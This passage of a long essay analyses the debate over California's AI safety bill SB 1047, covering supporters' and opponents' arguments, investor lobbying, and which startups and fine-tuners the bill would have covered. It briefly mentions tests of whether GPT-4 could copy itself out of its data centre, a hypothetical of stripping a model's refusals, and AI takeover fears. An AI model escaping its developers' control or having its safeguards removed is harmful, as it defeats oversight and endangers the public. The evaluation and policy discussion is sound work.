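Another objection, from a commenter on Aaronson's post, was that a court would compare a company's plan with those of its rivals, so the safest legal strategy would be to copy everyone else. Every company could then overlook the same danger. This is a good objection, and supporters had only a partial answer. Because the plans and test results would be public, outsiders could look for the gap. Mowshowitz valued the bill mainly for this reason, and called it "at heart" a transparency bill.

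### What the largest companies already did

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether it could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself out of its data centre, and found that it could not. Anthropic ran similar tests, and both companies had published policies on what results would make them stop. Mowshowitz gave these examples in May and observed that these measures had clearly not prevented either company from building leading models.

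Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made the same case to business readers. Bengio (2024), *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written that the bill would harm American AI. Wiener's office facilitated the article. Bengio called the bill "light touch" and "a bare minimum". He wrote that its requirements closely matched what leading companies had promised the White House and the AI summit in Seoul, and that turning these promises into law would stop a careless company from gaining an advantage over a careful one. He also hoped for "additional key amendments" to meet some of industry's concerns.

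Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks, but he also wrote, "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework." These positions are compatible because the bill would have had an outside auditor check the companies' work. But opponents counted the audits among the bill's burdens. His comparison with medicines, aircraft and food was also unlikely to win over people who think those industries are over-regulated. Ball had joked in February that nobody would want a bumper sticker saying "let's make building AI more like building airplanes". The comparison also made SB 1047 sound stricter than it was, since the bill would not have required new models to get the official approval that new drugs need.

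Supporters thought compliance would cost very little compared with training. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, guessed that safety testing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of training. For audits, Mowshowitz relied on a prediction market he had set up, which gave an 81 percent chance that a company could buy one for under $500,000, though he admitted that few people had traded in it. He thought audits were highly unlikely to cost more than 1 percent of a model's training computation over its life. Three annual audits at $500,000 each would cost 1.5 percent for a $100 million model, which is more than he estimated but still a small sum for such a company.

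Ball objected to the audits only partly because of their cost. In *SB 1047 is Amended* he wrote that they might be a good idea in the long run, but that the methods were too new and that the federal government should regulate a new market in AI auditing. He seems right that the methods were too new in 2024. The bill delayed the audits until 2026 and left the agency to write rules for them, which would have given auditors some time but not much.

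Aaronson told commenters that anyone who thought it ridiculous that current AI could cause serious harm should not mind a liability rule that has little effect until such harm occurs. His argument works for damages, but the developer of a harmless model would still need a plan, an audit and a signed statement every year.

Mowshowitz also checked whether share prices responded to the bill's prospects. On 17 September 2024, after Newsom made discouraging remarks about the bill, its chance of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. Technology shares did not visibly react, and they did not jump on the Monday after the veto either. Mowshowitz thought that Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, would have risen if the bill had threatened AI progress in general. This is decent evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would have crippled AI development. It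 is little help in judging whether the bill would have hurt unlisted startups or discouraged open models, and a loss of a percent or so would have been indistinguishable from ordinary price movements.

### How a light bill could also be sweeping

Ball disagreed with supporters who had in various ways called the bill light touch. "It was a sweeping bill," he wrote in Hyperdimensional the day after the veto. He observed that only liability for developers had received much public debate, although the major provisions also included audits, a new regulator and customer checks for data centres. He argued that when a provision as large as the data-centre checks is hardly discussed, the bill covers too much.

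Aaronson's short summary of the bill leaves out the audits, the data-centre checks and the board. Mowshowitz covered all of them and thought none was a serious burden. He could hardly imagine a future in which nobody checked who was buying enough computing power to train a frontier model. But he was "most sympathetic" to putting those checks in a separate bill, which concedes some of Ball's point. Cloud providers and auditors would also have had duties without training any models, so "a few companies" is a slight undercount.

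Ball counted the subjects the bill dealt with, while its supporters counted the companies it covered and the money they would spend. A law can cover four developers lightly and still deal with many subjects. Whether the bill seems light also depends on what it is compared with. Mowshowitz compared it with the European Union's AI Act, which regulates many uses of AI and which he considered far worse. Later writers compared it with SB 53, California's narrower law of 2025. Lawfare, a site on law and security, called SB 1047 "sweeping", and *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, published by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, called it "heavy-handed".

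Supporters sometimes overstated how light the bill was. Nathan Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, said it had been light-touch "from its earliest stages". That description is hard to apply to the February draft, which included a Frontier Model Division and certification under penalty of perjury. Opponents misdescribed the bill more often, though. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed errors about perjury, the kill switch, the safety standard and which developers the bill covered.

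The bill would have been most burdensome for a developer who wanted to release the weights of a dangerous model. Another of Aaronson's commenters, Nick Moran, pointed out that the developer had to guard against altered copies, including copies combined with other software, however much that cost. He did not see how anyone could test for all that, even in principle, and concluded that the bill effectively outlawed releasing a covered model's weights.

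Aaronson replied with a hypothetical example in which a company finds that its model can help almost anyone start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals with a day of computing, and a third uses the result to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought the company and the second person were guilty of something like reckless endangerment. If the threat of liability stopped the company from publishing, he wrote, that would be "the intended effect".

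This answers the moral question better than Moran's practical one. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, but a developer whose model had passed its tests would still have wondered how many later modifications it had to anticipate. The bill's supporters also did not expect it to be light in every case. Bengio wrote that for open models much more advanced than today's, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". Mowshowitz said the bill would slow AI substantially only if a company could not release a model while taking reasonable care against catastrophe, and in that case he wanted the company to wait.

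He named three good reasons to oppose the final bill: disbelief in catastrophic harm from AI, opposition to regulation on principle, and a belief that companies should go ahead even when they are negligent about catastrophe. He also allowed that someone might estimate the costs and benefits differently. Ball fits none of the three. He thought catastrophic harm was possible and supported some rules for frontier models, but he wanted evidence of the danger before California passed a law like this one.

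### A mild law now or a harsh one later

"A crisis does not typically make good law," Mowshowitz wrote. If an AI system caused a disaster while there were no rules, legislators would be under pressure to act at once, and he told opponents they would like the result "a hell of a lot less" than SB 1047. He aimed this argument at people who care more about growth than about AI risk, because even someone who doubts that a disaster is coming has reason to fear the response to one.

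But a legislature that has passed a mild law can still pass a harsh one the week after a disaster. The argument works only if the mild law makes the disaster less likely or the response better informed. Mowshowitz thought it would do both, since publishing their plans would push companies to be more careful, and lawmakers who could already see what companies were doing would make fewer mistakes when they had to act quickly. The second claim is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the safety plans being good.

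Opponents feared instead that a mild law would lead to harsher ones. Aaronson thought their case made sense only as a fear that people worried about catastrophe, once they gained influence over policy, would go on to kill the industry. He answered that the same reasoning would rule out any AI regulation. That is a fair reply to the general argument but is less effective against Ball, who pointed to specific provisions that later regulators could build on, such as the annual assessment of how a model might still cause harm.

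After the veto, supporters warned that a worse bill could follow even without a disaster. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, which had criticised the bill in May, wrote that opponents "will regret" rejecting the narrow approach. He expected California's next attempt to be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", a reference to the actors' union, many of whose members had campaigned for SB 1047. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should now join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in seeking one much broader bill.

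Ball agreed that worse bills were possible, and wrote that many of the actors who supported SB 1047 simply disliked AI. But he considered the AI-safety movement a long-term friend of technological progress, and urged it not to form an "unholy alliance". He proposed splitting SB 1047 up instead. He bet that "something sensible would emerge" if people on both sides worked seriously on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency alone.

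California's next major bill on frontier models, SB 53, came out closer to what Ball had hoped for than to what Hammond had feared. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Mowshowitz had thought it unlikely that rejecting SB 1047 would lead to a better bill, though he said after the veto that things could work out well the next year. Whether SB 53 proved him wrong depends on whether a lighter bill counts as a better one. His warning about laws written after a disaster is harder to check, because SB 53 did not follow one.

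### Supporters who wanted changes, and critics who thought it too weak

Mowshowitz asked for two corrections in May, one of them to the rule on who was responsible for a modified model. Under the bill's text at that time, someone could take a weak open model, train it much further, and leave the original developer responsible for the result. He proposed making the new developer responsible once the extra training passed 25 percent of the original computation or 10²⁶ operations, whichever was lower. The legislature adopted the idea with different numbers.

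The bill's test was how much harder a harm would be to cause without access to any covered model. His other correction was to count covered models already known to be safe as part of what people could use anyway. The final text did not do this. Its exception for publicly available information applied only to information from sources other than covered models, so a company could not use it for information the user could also have got from a rival's covered model.

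Others thought the August amendments had ruined the bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha, who run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, had admired the February draft. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they wrote that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". Because the attorney general could no longer sue before a model caused harm, they said the new version was like holding an offshore oil company accountable for negligence only after a spill.

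That was wrong. As the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained, a court could still step in before any harm, for example by ordering a developer to fix a serious vulnerability. Eleveld and Jaisimha also regretted losing the Frontier Model Division as an enforcer, but enforcement had always been the attorney general's job. They had a better point about politics, fearing that legislators would pass a weak bill, decide that they had dealt with AI and ignore it in later sessions. Ball, by contrast, expected SB 1047 to lead to more regulation. Because the bill was vetoed, neither prediction was tested.

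The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, also disliked the weaker standard of care. He still wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but warned that it "won't be nearly enough".

Mowshowitz made a fuller case than these critics that the bill was too weak. If the whole industry is reckless, a standard based partly on industry practice is too low. Fines after a catastrophe are useless if the company cannot pay or nobody is left to collect them. Without the Division, it was unclear who in the state government would come to understand frontier models. The $10 million ceiling on data-centre fines was so low compared with the cost of a training run that an operator might choose to pay the fine. He still supported the bill, because he thought the government most needed to know what the companies were doing.

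Aaronson wrote that for people who expect AI to improve itself suddenly and take over, SB 1047 might be "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". He thought such a law would do the most good if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond step by step, as they had with earlier technologies.

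## How investors and founders divided

Unlike most of the commentators, investors and founders stood to gain or lose money from SB 1047, and most of those who took a public position wanted the bill stopped. More than 150 organisations and individuals registered opposition, over three times as many as registered support, according to a Senate analysis cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The opponents included AI companies, venture capital firms, trade groups and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

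### Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz

By 7 June 2024, AI entrepreneurs were stepping up their opposition to the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). Two weeks later, the startup incubator Y Combinator published a letter opposing it. More than 140 founders signed, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) in Politico's California newsletter. An opponents' page, Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, lists a founder-led statement with 144 signers, all from Y Combinator companies, while The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) gives "more than 130". The signatures show that Y Combinator could mobilise its own network quickly, but they are poor evidence of what founders in general thought.

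Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes the signatories' argument that the law should hold the people who misuse a model responsible rather than its developers. This was a serious position, and the R Street Institute largely shared it. Perjury requires a knowing lie, however, so the signatories were wrong to warn that the bill's perjury clause could send developers to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction.

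Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, ran the most visible campaign. It set up a website against the bill, as From the New World noted with approval. In late June it released an open letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", according to Fortune (2024). On the firm's podcast, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, its partner Anjney Midha (2024) told listeners to read the bill, phone their Assembly member and post about it online.

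Midha called the safety concerns "largely science fiction" and wanted "zero liability at the model layer". He compared models to databases and thought the law should target the people who misuse them. His position went further than that of Dean Ball, who favoured some reporting rules for frontier models. Midha would rather have seen public money go into AI systems that defend against attacks.

The podcast described the bill inaccurately. Midha said developers would have to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for the harms it listed. The journalist Garrison Lovely and his co-author Shakeel Hashim called this false. Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that the bill required only "reasonable assurance". Midha's interviewer claimed that a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill. That confuses a computer's speed with the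 total number of operations in a training run. The firm later cited a figure of 15.8 trillion operations a second for an iPhone 14. At that speed, the phone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Midha sensibly asked whether the $100 million cost threshold included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The enrolled bill counted only the cost of computing power.

Martin Casado, another partner at the firm, called the bill "an attack on AI innovation". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who also fought the bill, later credited him in *A victory for innovation and open source* with organising "significant community efforts" against it. In September, 228 people, many of them founders, signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Newsom to veto the bill. The letter closely resembles Andreessen Horowitz's June letter in wording, which suggests a connection but does not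 establish who organised the September letter.

The industry's trade association, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), also opposed the bill. In August, NVCA (2024) objected that it would add to a patchwork of inconsistent rules and introduce new criteria such as "hazardous capabilities", a term from the early drafts. In a second letter, dated 12 September, NVCA (2024) wrote on behalf of hundreds of venture firms and the companies they fund to ask Newsom for a veto.

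After the veto, Casado said he did not want to keep driving the debate on AI regulation, according to Brice's *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation* (2024). But his firm later became a major funder of political campaigns over AI.

### Wiener's reply and the firm's answer

Senator Wiener answered both firms in a public letter on 1 July. Wiener (2024) complained that neither firm had ever sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, although he had approached Y Combinator for advice in 2023, before introducing it. In response to their claims, he wrote that honest mistakes were not perjury and that the duty to shut a model down did not cover copies that had left the developer's possession. He also argued that courts could not apply the bill to search algorithms, because it covered only models above both the computing and cost thresholds.

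He was also impatient with the threat that companies would leave. People had said for years that regulation would drive technology firms to Miami or Austin, but he wrote that those cities "are not a thing" as centres of frontier innovation. He also argued that moving would not help a developer, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in California.

In his letter, Wiener accused his opponents of misreading the bill, but he made a significant error himself by describing its enforcement as milder than it was. He wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then followed. The text at the time did not make fines depend on harm, so the state could have sought them over a violation that hurt nobody.

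Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter that was far more careful than the podcast. a16z (2024) pointed out that no provision limited the bill to developers doing business in California. If a court therefore presumed that the bill applied only within the state, developers could escape it by moving out. Wiener had compared his bill to California's privacy law, but that law does refer to doing business in the state, so the firm had found a real gap in the drafting.

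The firm also argued that the bill would violate the US Constitution by burdening commerce between states. This is in tension with the claim that out-of-state developers could ignore it. But lawyers often make conflicting arguments in case one fails, and a court might have accepted either.

Ramaswamy conceded that perjury "generally" involved purposeful conduct. But he still worried that executives would have to swear to inherently imprecise judgements, such as how large a possible harm might be, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the documents long and useless.

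He also noticed that the shutdown clause applied the limit "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. Brookings, which otherwise criticized the opposition, agreed that this wording was ambiguous, and the August amendments fixed it. The firm was less convincing about startups. It called the $100 million floor "largely meaningless" because several young companies had raised more than that, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on computing for one model.

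The letter shows Andreessen Horowitz could produce the kind of detailed criticism Wiener had asked for. But it arrived with less than a month left in the session, and it contained objections instead of the alternative wording he wanted.

### Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan

Some investors worked against the bill less publicly. In the Politico article *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, White and Korte (2024) named Ron Conway, Garry Tan and Marc Andreessen among the wealthy venture capitalists who fought it. Conway is an early-stage investor who has long been active in San Francisco politics and has supported both Newsom and Wiener. Tan runs Y Combinator and takes part in fights between the city's Democratic factions. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, praised Newsom's "leadership" after the veto. Tan said he was grateful, and Conway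 offered to work with the governor on a safety framework.

Conway has the best-documented tie to Newsom. He helped organise the technology industry against the 2021 recall election and gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep Newsom in office. Scott Alexander reported this on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill. Alexander wrote that Conway "apparently lobbied against the bill" and "plausibly" topped the list of people Newsom owed favours. He wrote only that something "vaguely similar probably applies" to Hoffman and Tan.

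Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an editorial in favour of the bill, reported that Conway had lobbied hard, "seemingly threatening to ruin Wiener's career", and that he held stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Those investments alone do not explain much, since OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic gave it qualified support. Alexander said he did not fully understand why Conway cared so much. The editorial also reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist.

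The accounts establish that these men opposed the bill, that Conway had helped Newsom politically, and that opponents employed lobbyists close to the governor. Their influence on the veto is an inference, since no account describes a conversation in which an investor changed Newsom's mind. He may have needed little persuading. He had rejected other bills that would have constrained technology companies, including one on self-driving trucks, and White and Korte considered this veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year.

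Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), but that sum covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies.

Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that a governor who might run for president in the next four to eight years would find it "a scary thing" to have angered many technology donors. That fear could put pressure on a governor even if no donor called. This seems the most plausible form of the argument about money, but also the hardest to test.

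### Musk and the founders who signed in support

Elon Musk's support for the bill was the hardest for opponents to explain. He runs Tesla and SpaceX, often complains about regulators, and had called Wiener an "utter scumbag". He also owned xAI, which was building frontier models that the bill could well have covered. Alexander wrote that Musk's endorsement excited him more than any other because nobody could dismiss Musk as a "nanny-state" Democrat trying to crush progress.

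Musk's support disproved the claim that only people who disliked technology wanted the bill. It is weaker evidence that the bill's arguments could persuade a typical investor, because Musk had worried about AI for years and Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, was his safety adviser at xAI. A filmmaker who interviewed people on both sides wrote in *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* that Musk's support came through that connection. Pluribus News called the endorsement tepid.

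Few founders joined him. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, published *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The statement named three startups among the bill's backers: Notion, Imbue and Magic.dev. It also mentioned praise from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, but named no venture capital firms.

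In a letter to Newsom and the legislature's leaders on 16 August 2024, Notion co-founder Simon Last explained why he supported the bill. Notion makes productivity software for over 100 million users and builds its AI features on other companies' models. Last wrote that Notion would "not face any new burdens" under the bill and that he was not worried about rules for its suppliers hurting it indirectly. He thought it would be crippling to make companies like his solely responsible for the safety of systems they had not developed.

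By this reasoning, Midha's proposal to regulate only how people use a model, with no liability for its developer, may put more of the burden on startups that build products with it. Last also rejected the idea that existing criminal law was enough, comparing it to opposing background checks for gun buyers because murder is already illegal. He expected modest rules to prevent the kind of accident that leads to "knee-jerk overregulation", an argument Mowshowitz also made.

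Many of the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter presumably also built on other people's models, so a company's place in the supply chain does not determine which side it took. Access to open-weight models seems to have mattered more. Founders feared losing the option to download a strong model for free instead of paying OpenAI or Google for one. The filmmaker met many of them at a San Francisco party celebrating the veto and thought their concern for open source was genuine.

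### Was the bill a plot by the largest companies?

Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would use the law to protect themselves from competition. He argued that large firms had "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to shape its definitions and small firms did not. The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned Congress about AI and asked for regulation. A law on large models therefore looked like something his company might want.

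OpenAI, Google and Meta spent the summer trying to defeat the bill, so the leading companies are unlikely to have designed it to shut out rivals. OpenAI urged Newsom not to sign it, according to Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024). Anthropic gave the bill qualified support only after Wiener accepted some of its amendments. Alexander complained that opponents still called it a big-company plot.

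A law can still protect large companies that did not ask for it. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the bill was "just going to empower people with more resources", and House Science Committee Democrats also warned that it could cement the dominance of large companies. Laws usually have this effect through compliance costs. A $500,000 audit would add a little under 0.5% to the cost of a $110 million model but only 0.05% to that of a $1 billion one. This would burden the smaller company more, but it would be unlikely to stop anyone who could afford the model. Companies below the bill's threshold would have had none of these costs, giving them a slight advantage over the leaders.

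The charge is more plausible for open models. The filmmaker, who rejected the claim about kill switches, agreed that the risk of liability would discourage Meta from releasing the weights of its Llama models. That would have removed a free competitor to the companies that sell access to closed models. OpenAI and Google would clearly have benefited, yet they opposed the bill, so they either doubted that this would happen or thought the bill would hurt them more than it helped.

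Large companies might also have later made their own practices the legal standard. They could have done so through the courts, which would have compared a developer's safety plan with those of similar firms, and through the board approving the state's rules, which would have had a seat for the AI industry. This is a reasonable worry about how the law might have worked, but it doesn't support the claim that these companies had plotted to pass it.

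### Conflicts of interest on both sides

Each side accused the other of hiding a financial interest. While the Center for AI Safety was helping to draft the bill, Hendrycks co-founded a startup that might have sold services to companies complying with it. Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to the bill, reported the connection. Ball repeated the charge there in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, and noted that Hendrycks had since announced that he would divest. Alexander estimated that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million in equity. The bill would have created demand for auditing and testing, so Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest. Giving up the shares was the right way to deal with it, and makes it hard to believe that he had pushed the bill for the money.

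Ball also thought that a long relationship with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, helped explain why Wiener listened to it on AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with the movement, had given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety and around $5 million to YIMBY groups, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. The grants are evidence of contact and shared allies, but they do not show that money determined Wiener's opinion. Supporters of the bill made the same unsupported inference when they attributed Newsom's veto to Conway's donations.

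Opponents faced a corresponding charge over Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who wrote an op-ed against the bill in Fortune. Andreessen Horowitz was a lead investor in her AI startup, which was worth over $1 billion. According to a passage Alexander quoted, neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited her had mentioned the investment. The filmmaker traced several talking points from Andreessen Horowitz to Li and then to Congress. That order suggests influence, but people who share a worry often use the same arguments, and Li may well have opposed the bill without any investor's encouragement.

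Obsolete's *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*, Lovely's index of his reporting, also points to Li's relationship with Marc Andreessen. The issue came up again after the veto, when Newsom chose her to help lead a group on AI safeguards. Li replied that if founders and academics had a conflict of interest in advising on policy, so did the leaders of the largest technology companies, who had always had "the biggest seat at the table". That is a fair defence of her place in the group, but it does not explain why readers of her op-ed were not told who had invested in her company.

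## Whether startups and open-source developers were covered

Opponents of SB 1047 often claimed both that it would regulate startups and that it would discourage larger companies from giving them free models. The final text almost completely rules out the first claim, because it imposed a developer's duties only on those who spent more than $100 million on computing for a new model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The second claim is harder to dismiss, and it depended partly on matters that no wording of the bill could have settled.

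### The clause on similar models

The February draft applied to startups because it covered models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations if they could match one trained with that many. It even included models that fell short on a particular benchmark but were similar in general capability, presumably so that a company couldn't avoid the law by doing badly on a single test. Dean Ball found this clause baffling and wrote in Hyperdimensional that someone might apply it to all general-purpose models. That seems unlikely, but even the narrow reading was bad for small companies.

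The draft would have covered a startup that found a way to match the best models of 2024 for $5 million. But the startup could have avoided most of the duties by certifying that its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had such a certificate. A startup well behind the leaders might have needed only this certificate. A startup could not have used the comparison if its model was likely to score higher than the other model on even one benchmark.

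The wording of the definition improved in the spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), analysing the March text, noted that the words "in 2024" had been left in by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them from the clause on computing power. The 16 April text on LegiScan dropped the phrase about general capability and compared other models with what 10²⁶ operations could achieve in 2024.

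This was clearer, but the standard would have stayed at its 2024 level while training got cheaper. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark roughly estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. If better methods halved the computing power needed each year, a developer could have reached the same standard in 2027 for an eighth of that, about $9 million to $14 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

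The amendment of 5 June removed the comparison and added the $100 million floor. After that, the startup with the $5 million model had no duties, even if its model was the best in the world. Mowshowitz disliked the change because the models outside the bill would keep getting stronger, which is also why startups should have welcomed it.

### Who was responsible for a fine-tuned model

Most startups adapt someone else's model instead of training a large one from scratch, and the early drafts were lenient toward them. The February text excluded from its definition of "developer" anyone who built an application on a model from another source. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, an explainer on a version from that spring, said people working with derivatives of existing models did not need to do anything, because all the requirements fell on the original developer.

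That was hard on the original developer, and amendments then moved the line three times.

| Version | When a fine-tuned model became the fine-tuner's responsibility |
|---|---|
| February to May | Never |
| 5 June | After more than 25 percent of the computing power used for the original |
| 18 June | After at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations |
| August | After at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million |

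Under the 25 percent rule, someone could have used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the bill's threshold for a new model, to alter a very large model trained with 10²⁷, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result. Setting the limit at a fixed number of operations avoided this problem. But the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed on 18 June set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, although it kept the $100 million minimum for new models.

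Andreessen Horowitz complained in August that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings listed this among the misrepresentations of the bill and said the firm had misread the definition of a developer. The firm seems to have been right about cost, however. At Clark's prices, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost $21 million to $33 million in 2024, so few startups were at risk of being covered yet, but the cost would have fallen every year. The August amendments fixed this by adding the $10 million floor.

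### Four cases under the final text

A startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning an open-weight model would have had no duties under SB 1047. In 2024 nobody would have had duties for such a model, because the bill did not yet cover any open model. Only the largest version of Llama 3, which Meta was still planning, might have come near the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even if the startup had used a later model that the bill did cover, it would not have counted as a developer. Its cloud provider would not have had to check its identity either, since $2 million could not buy enough computing power to make a covered model.

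Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative excluded a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less. That probably would not have helped the original developer much, because its testing had to address "post-training modifications", which under LegiScan's enrolled text included fine-tuning at any price. A copy combined with other software also counted as a derivative whatever it cost, and most startups would combine the model with their own software.

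A startup that spent $12 million fine-tuning another developer's model would have had no obligations under SB 1047. The enrolled text covered fine-tuning only if it passed a computing limit as well as costing more than $10 million. At Clark's prices, $12 million would have bought between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, at most a little over half of what was needed. The startup's model would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take care with it. People were more likely to get this case wrong than any other, because Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* and Calvin's summary both gave $10 million as the line for fine-tuning.

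Once the price of 10²⁶ operations fell to $40 million, however, the same $12 million would have bought 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the startup would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that followed. An audit at $500,000, the upper figure Mowshowitz considered likely, would have added about 4 percent to the cost of the computing. The claim that the bill affected only a few very rich companies is weakest here, though the state could have raised the computing limit starting in 2027.

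The startup could also have built on other people's work without adding their spending to its own. If one company had spent $8 million fine-tuning a model and another had spent $4 million more on the result, neither would have become a developer under the bill. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from deliberately splitting a project to stay under the limit.

The third case is a laboratory that spends $150 million on computing for a new model. At Clark's prices, that buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model passes both limits and the laboratory has the full list of duties, even if it is one year old or has ten employees. The bill covered a startup of this kind, and supporters who said that it exempted startups were using the word to mean smaller companies. If the $150 million also had to pay for staff and data, and only $90 million went to computing,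 the laboratory would have no duties.

Foley & Lardner (2024) thought the July text left it unclear how the restrictions would affect companies that used their models in-house. The enrolled text would have required a company to assess an unreleased model before using it in its own business, so keeping a model private would not have exempted the company.

If the laboratory publishes the weights of its $150 million model, its existing duties still apply. It does not have to shut down copies on other people's machines or protect them from hackers, and it has to report incidents in derivatives only if it controls them. But its duty to take reasonable care over safeguards and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk both extend to derivatives that other people control. The laboratory also has to take reasonable care that people can trace a derivative's actions, which is difficult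 once strangers are running altered copies.

People who downloaded the model would have had no duties under the bill unless they exceeded both fine-tuning limits. The laboratory that released it would also have had to send the attorney general a statement every year for as long as the model remained in public use or available for it. That duty might never have ended, because a laboratory cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The laboratory could perhaps have argued that the duty ended when it stopped offering the weights itself, since the remaining copies were derivatives outside its control.

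### Fei-Fei Li and the kill switch

In a Fortune (2024) op-ed published on 6 August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI". One of her reasons was the shutdown requirement, which she called a kill switch. According to Brookings' summary, she argued that the requirement would kill open-source AI because developers cannot control a model once they have released it.

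No version of the bill clearly required what she described. The February draft did not specify whose copies a developer had to be able to shut down. Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047* took it to mean only the developer's own, and objected that this would make the shutdown useless in an emergency. The 5 June amendment limited the duty to copies held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models released under standard licences that the parties had not negotiated separately, as most open models are.

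Two weeks later the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote the clause. The limit on control now applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model" itself, which created the ambiguity that Andreessen Horowitz noticed. The committee assured the open-source community that it could "rest easy" about kill switches, but someone who read the definition without the committee's analysis could reasonably have worried.

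This was the current text when Li wrote, but her reading was probably wrong. The bill classed an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so the clause's limit on the duty applied to a copy on a student's computer. If "a covered model" had meant every copy everywhere, that limit would have served no purpose, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus told her that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not apply to open models that had left the developer's control.

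The August amendments removed the ambiguity, but the worry remained. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview about whether Newsom would sign the bill, the law professor Mark Lemley said that companies releasing open code could not track changes to it or make sure that an "off switch" worked. He was right that they could not track the changes, but by then the bill did not require the switch to work on copies they had given away.

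Li was also mistaken if she thought the bill would regulate universities. No academic group was spending $100 million on computing for one model, and a student who fine-tuned an open model for a thesis would have had no duties under the bill. She made a better argument in the same paragraph of her op-ed when she asked how universities would train people without access to suitable models. Startups shared that concern, which did not depend on the kill switch.

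### The free models that startups might have lost

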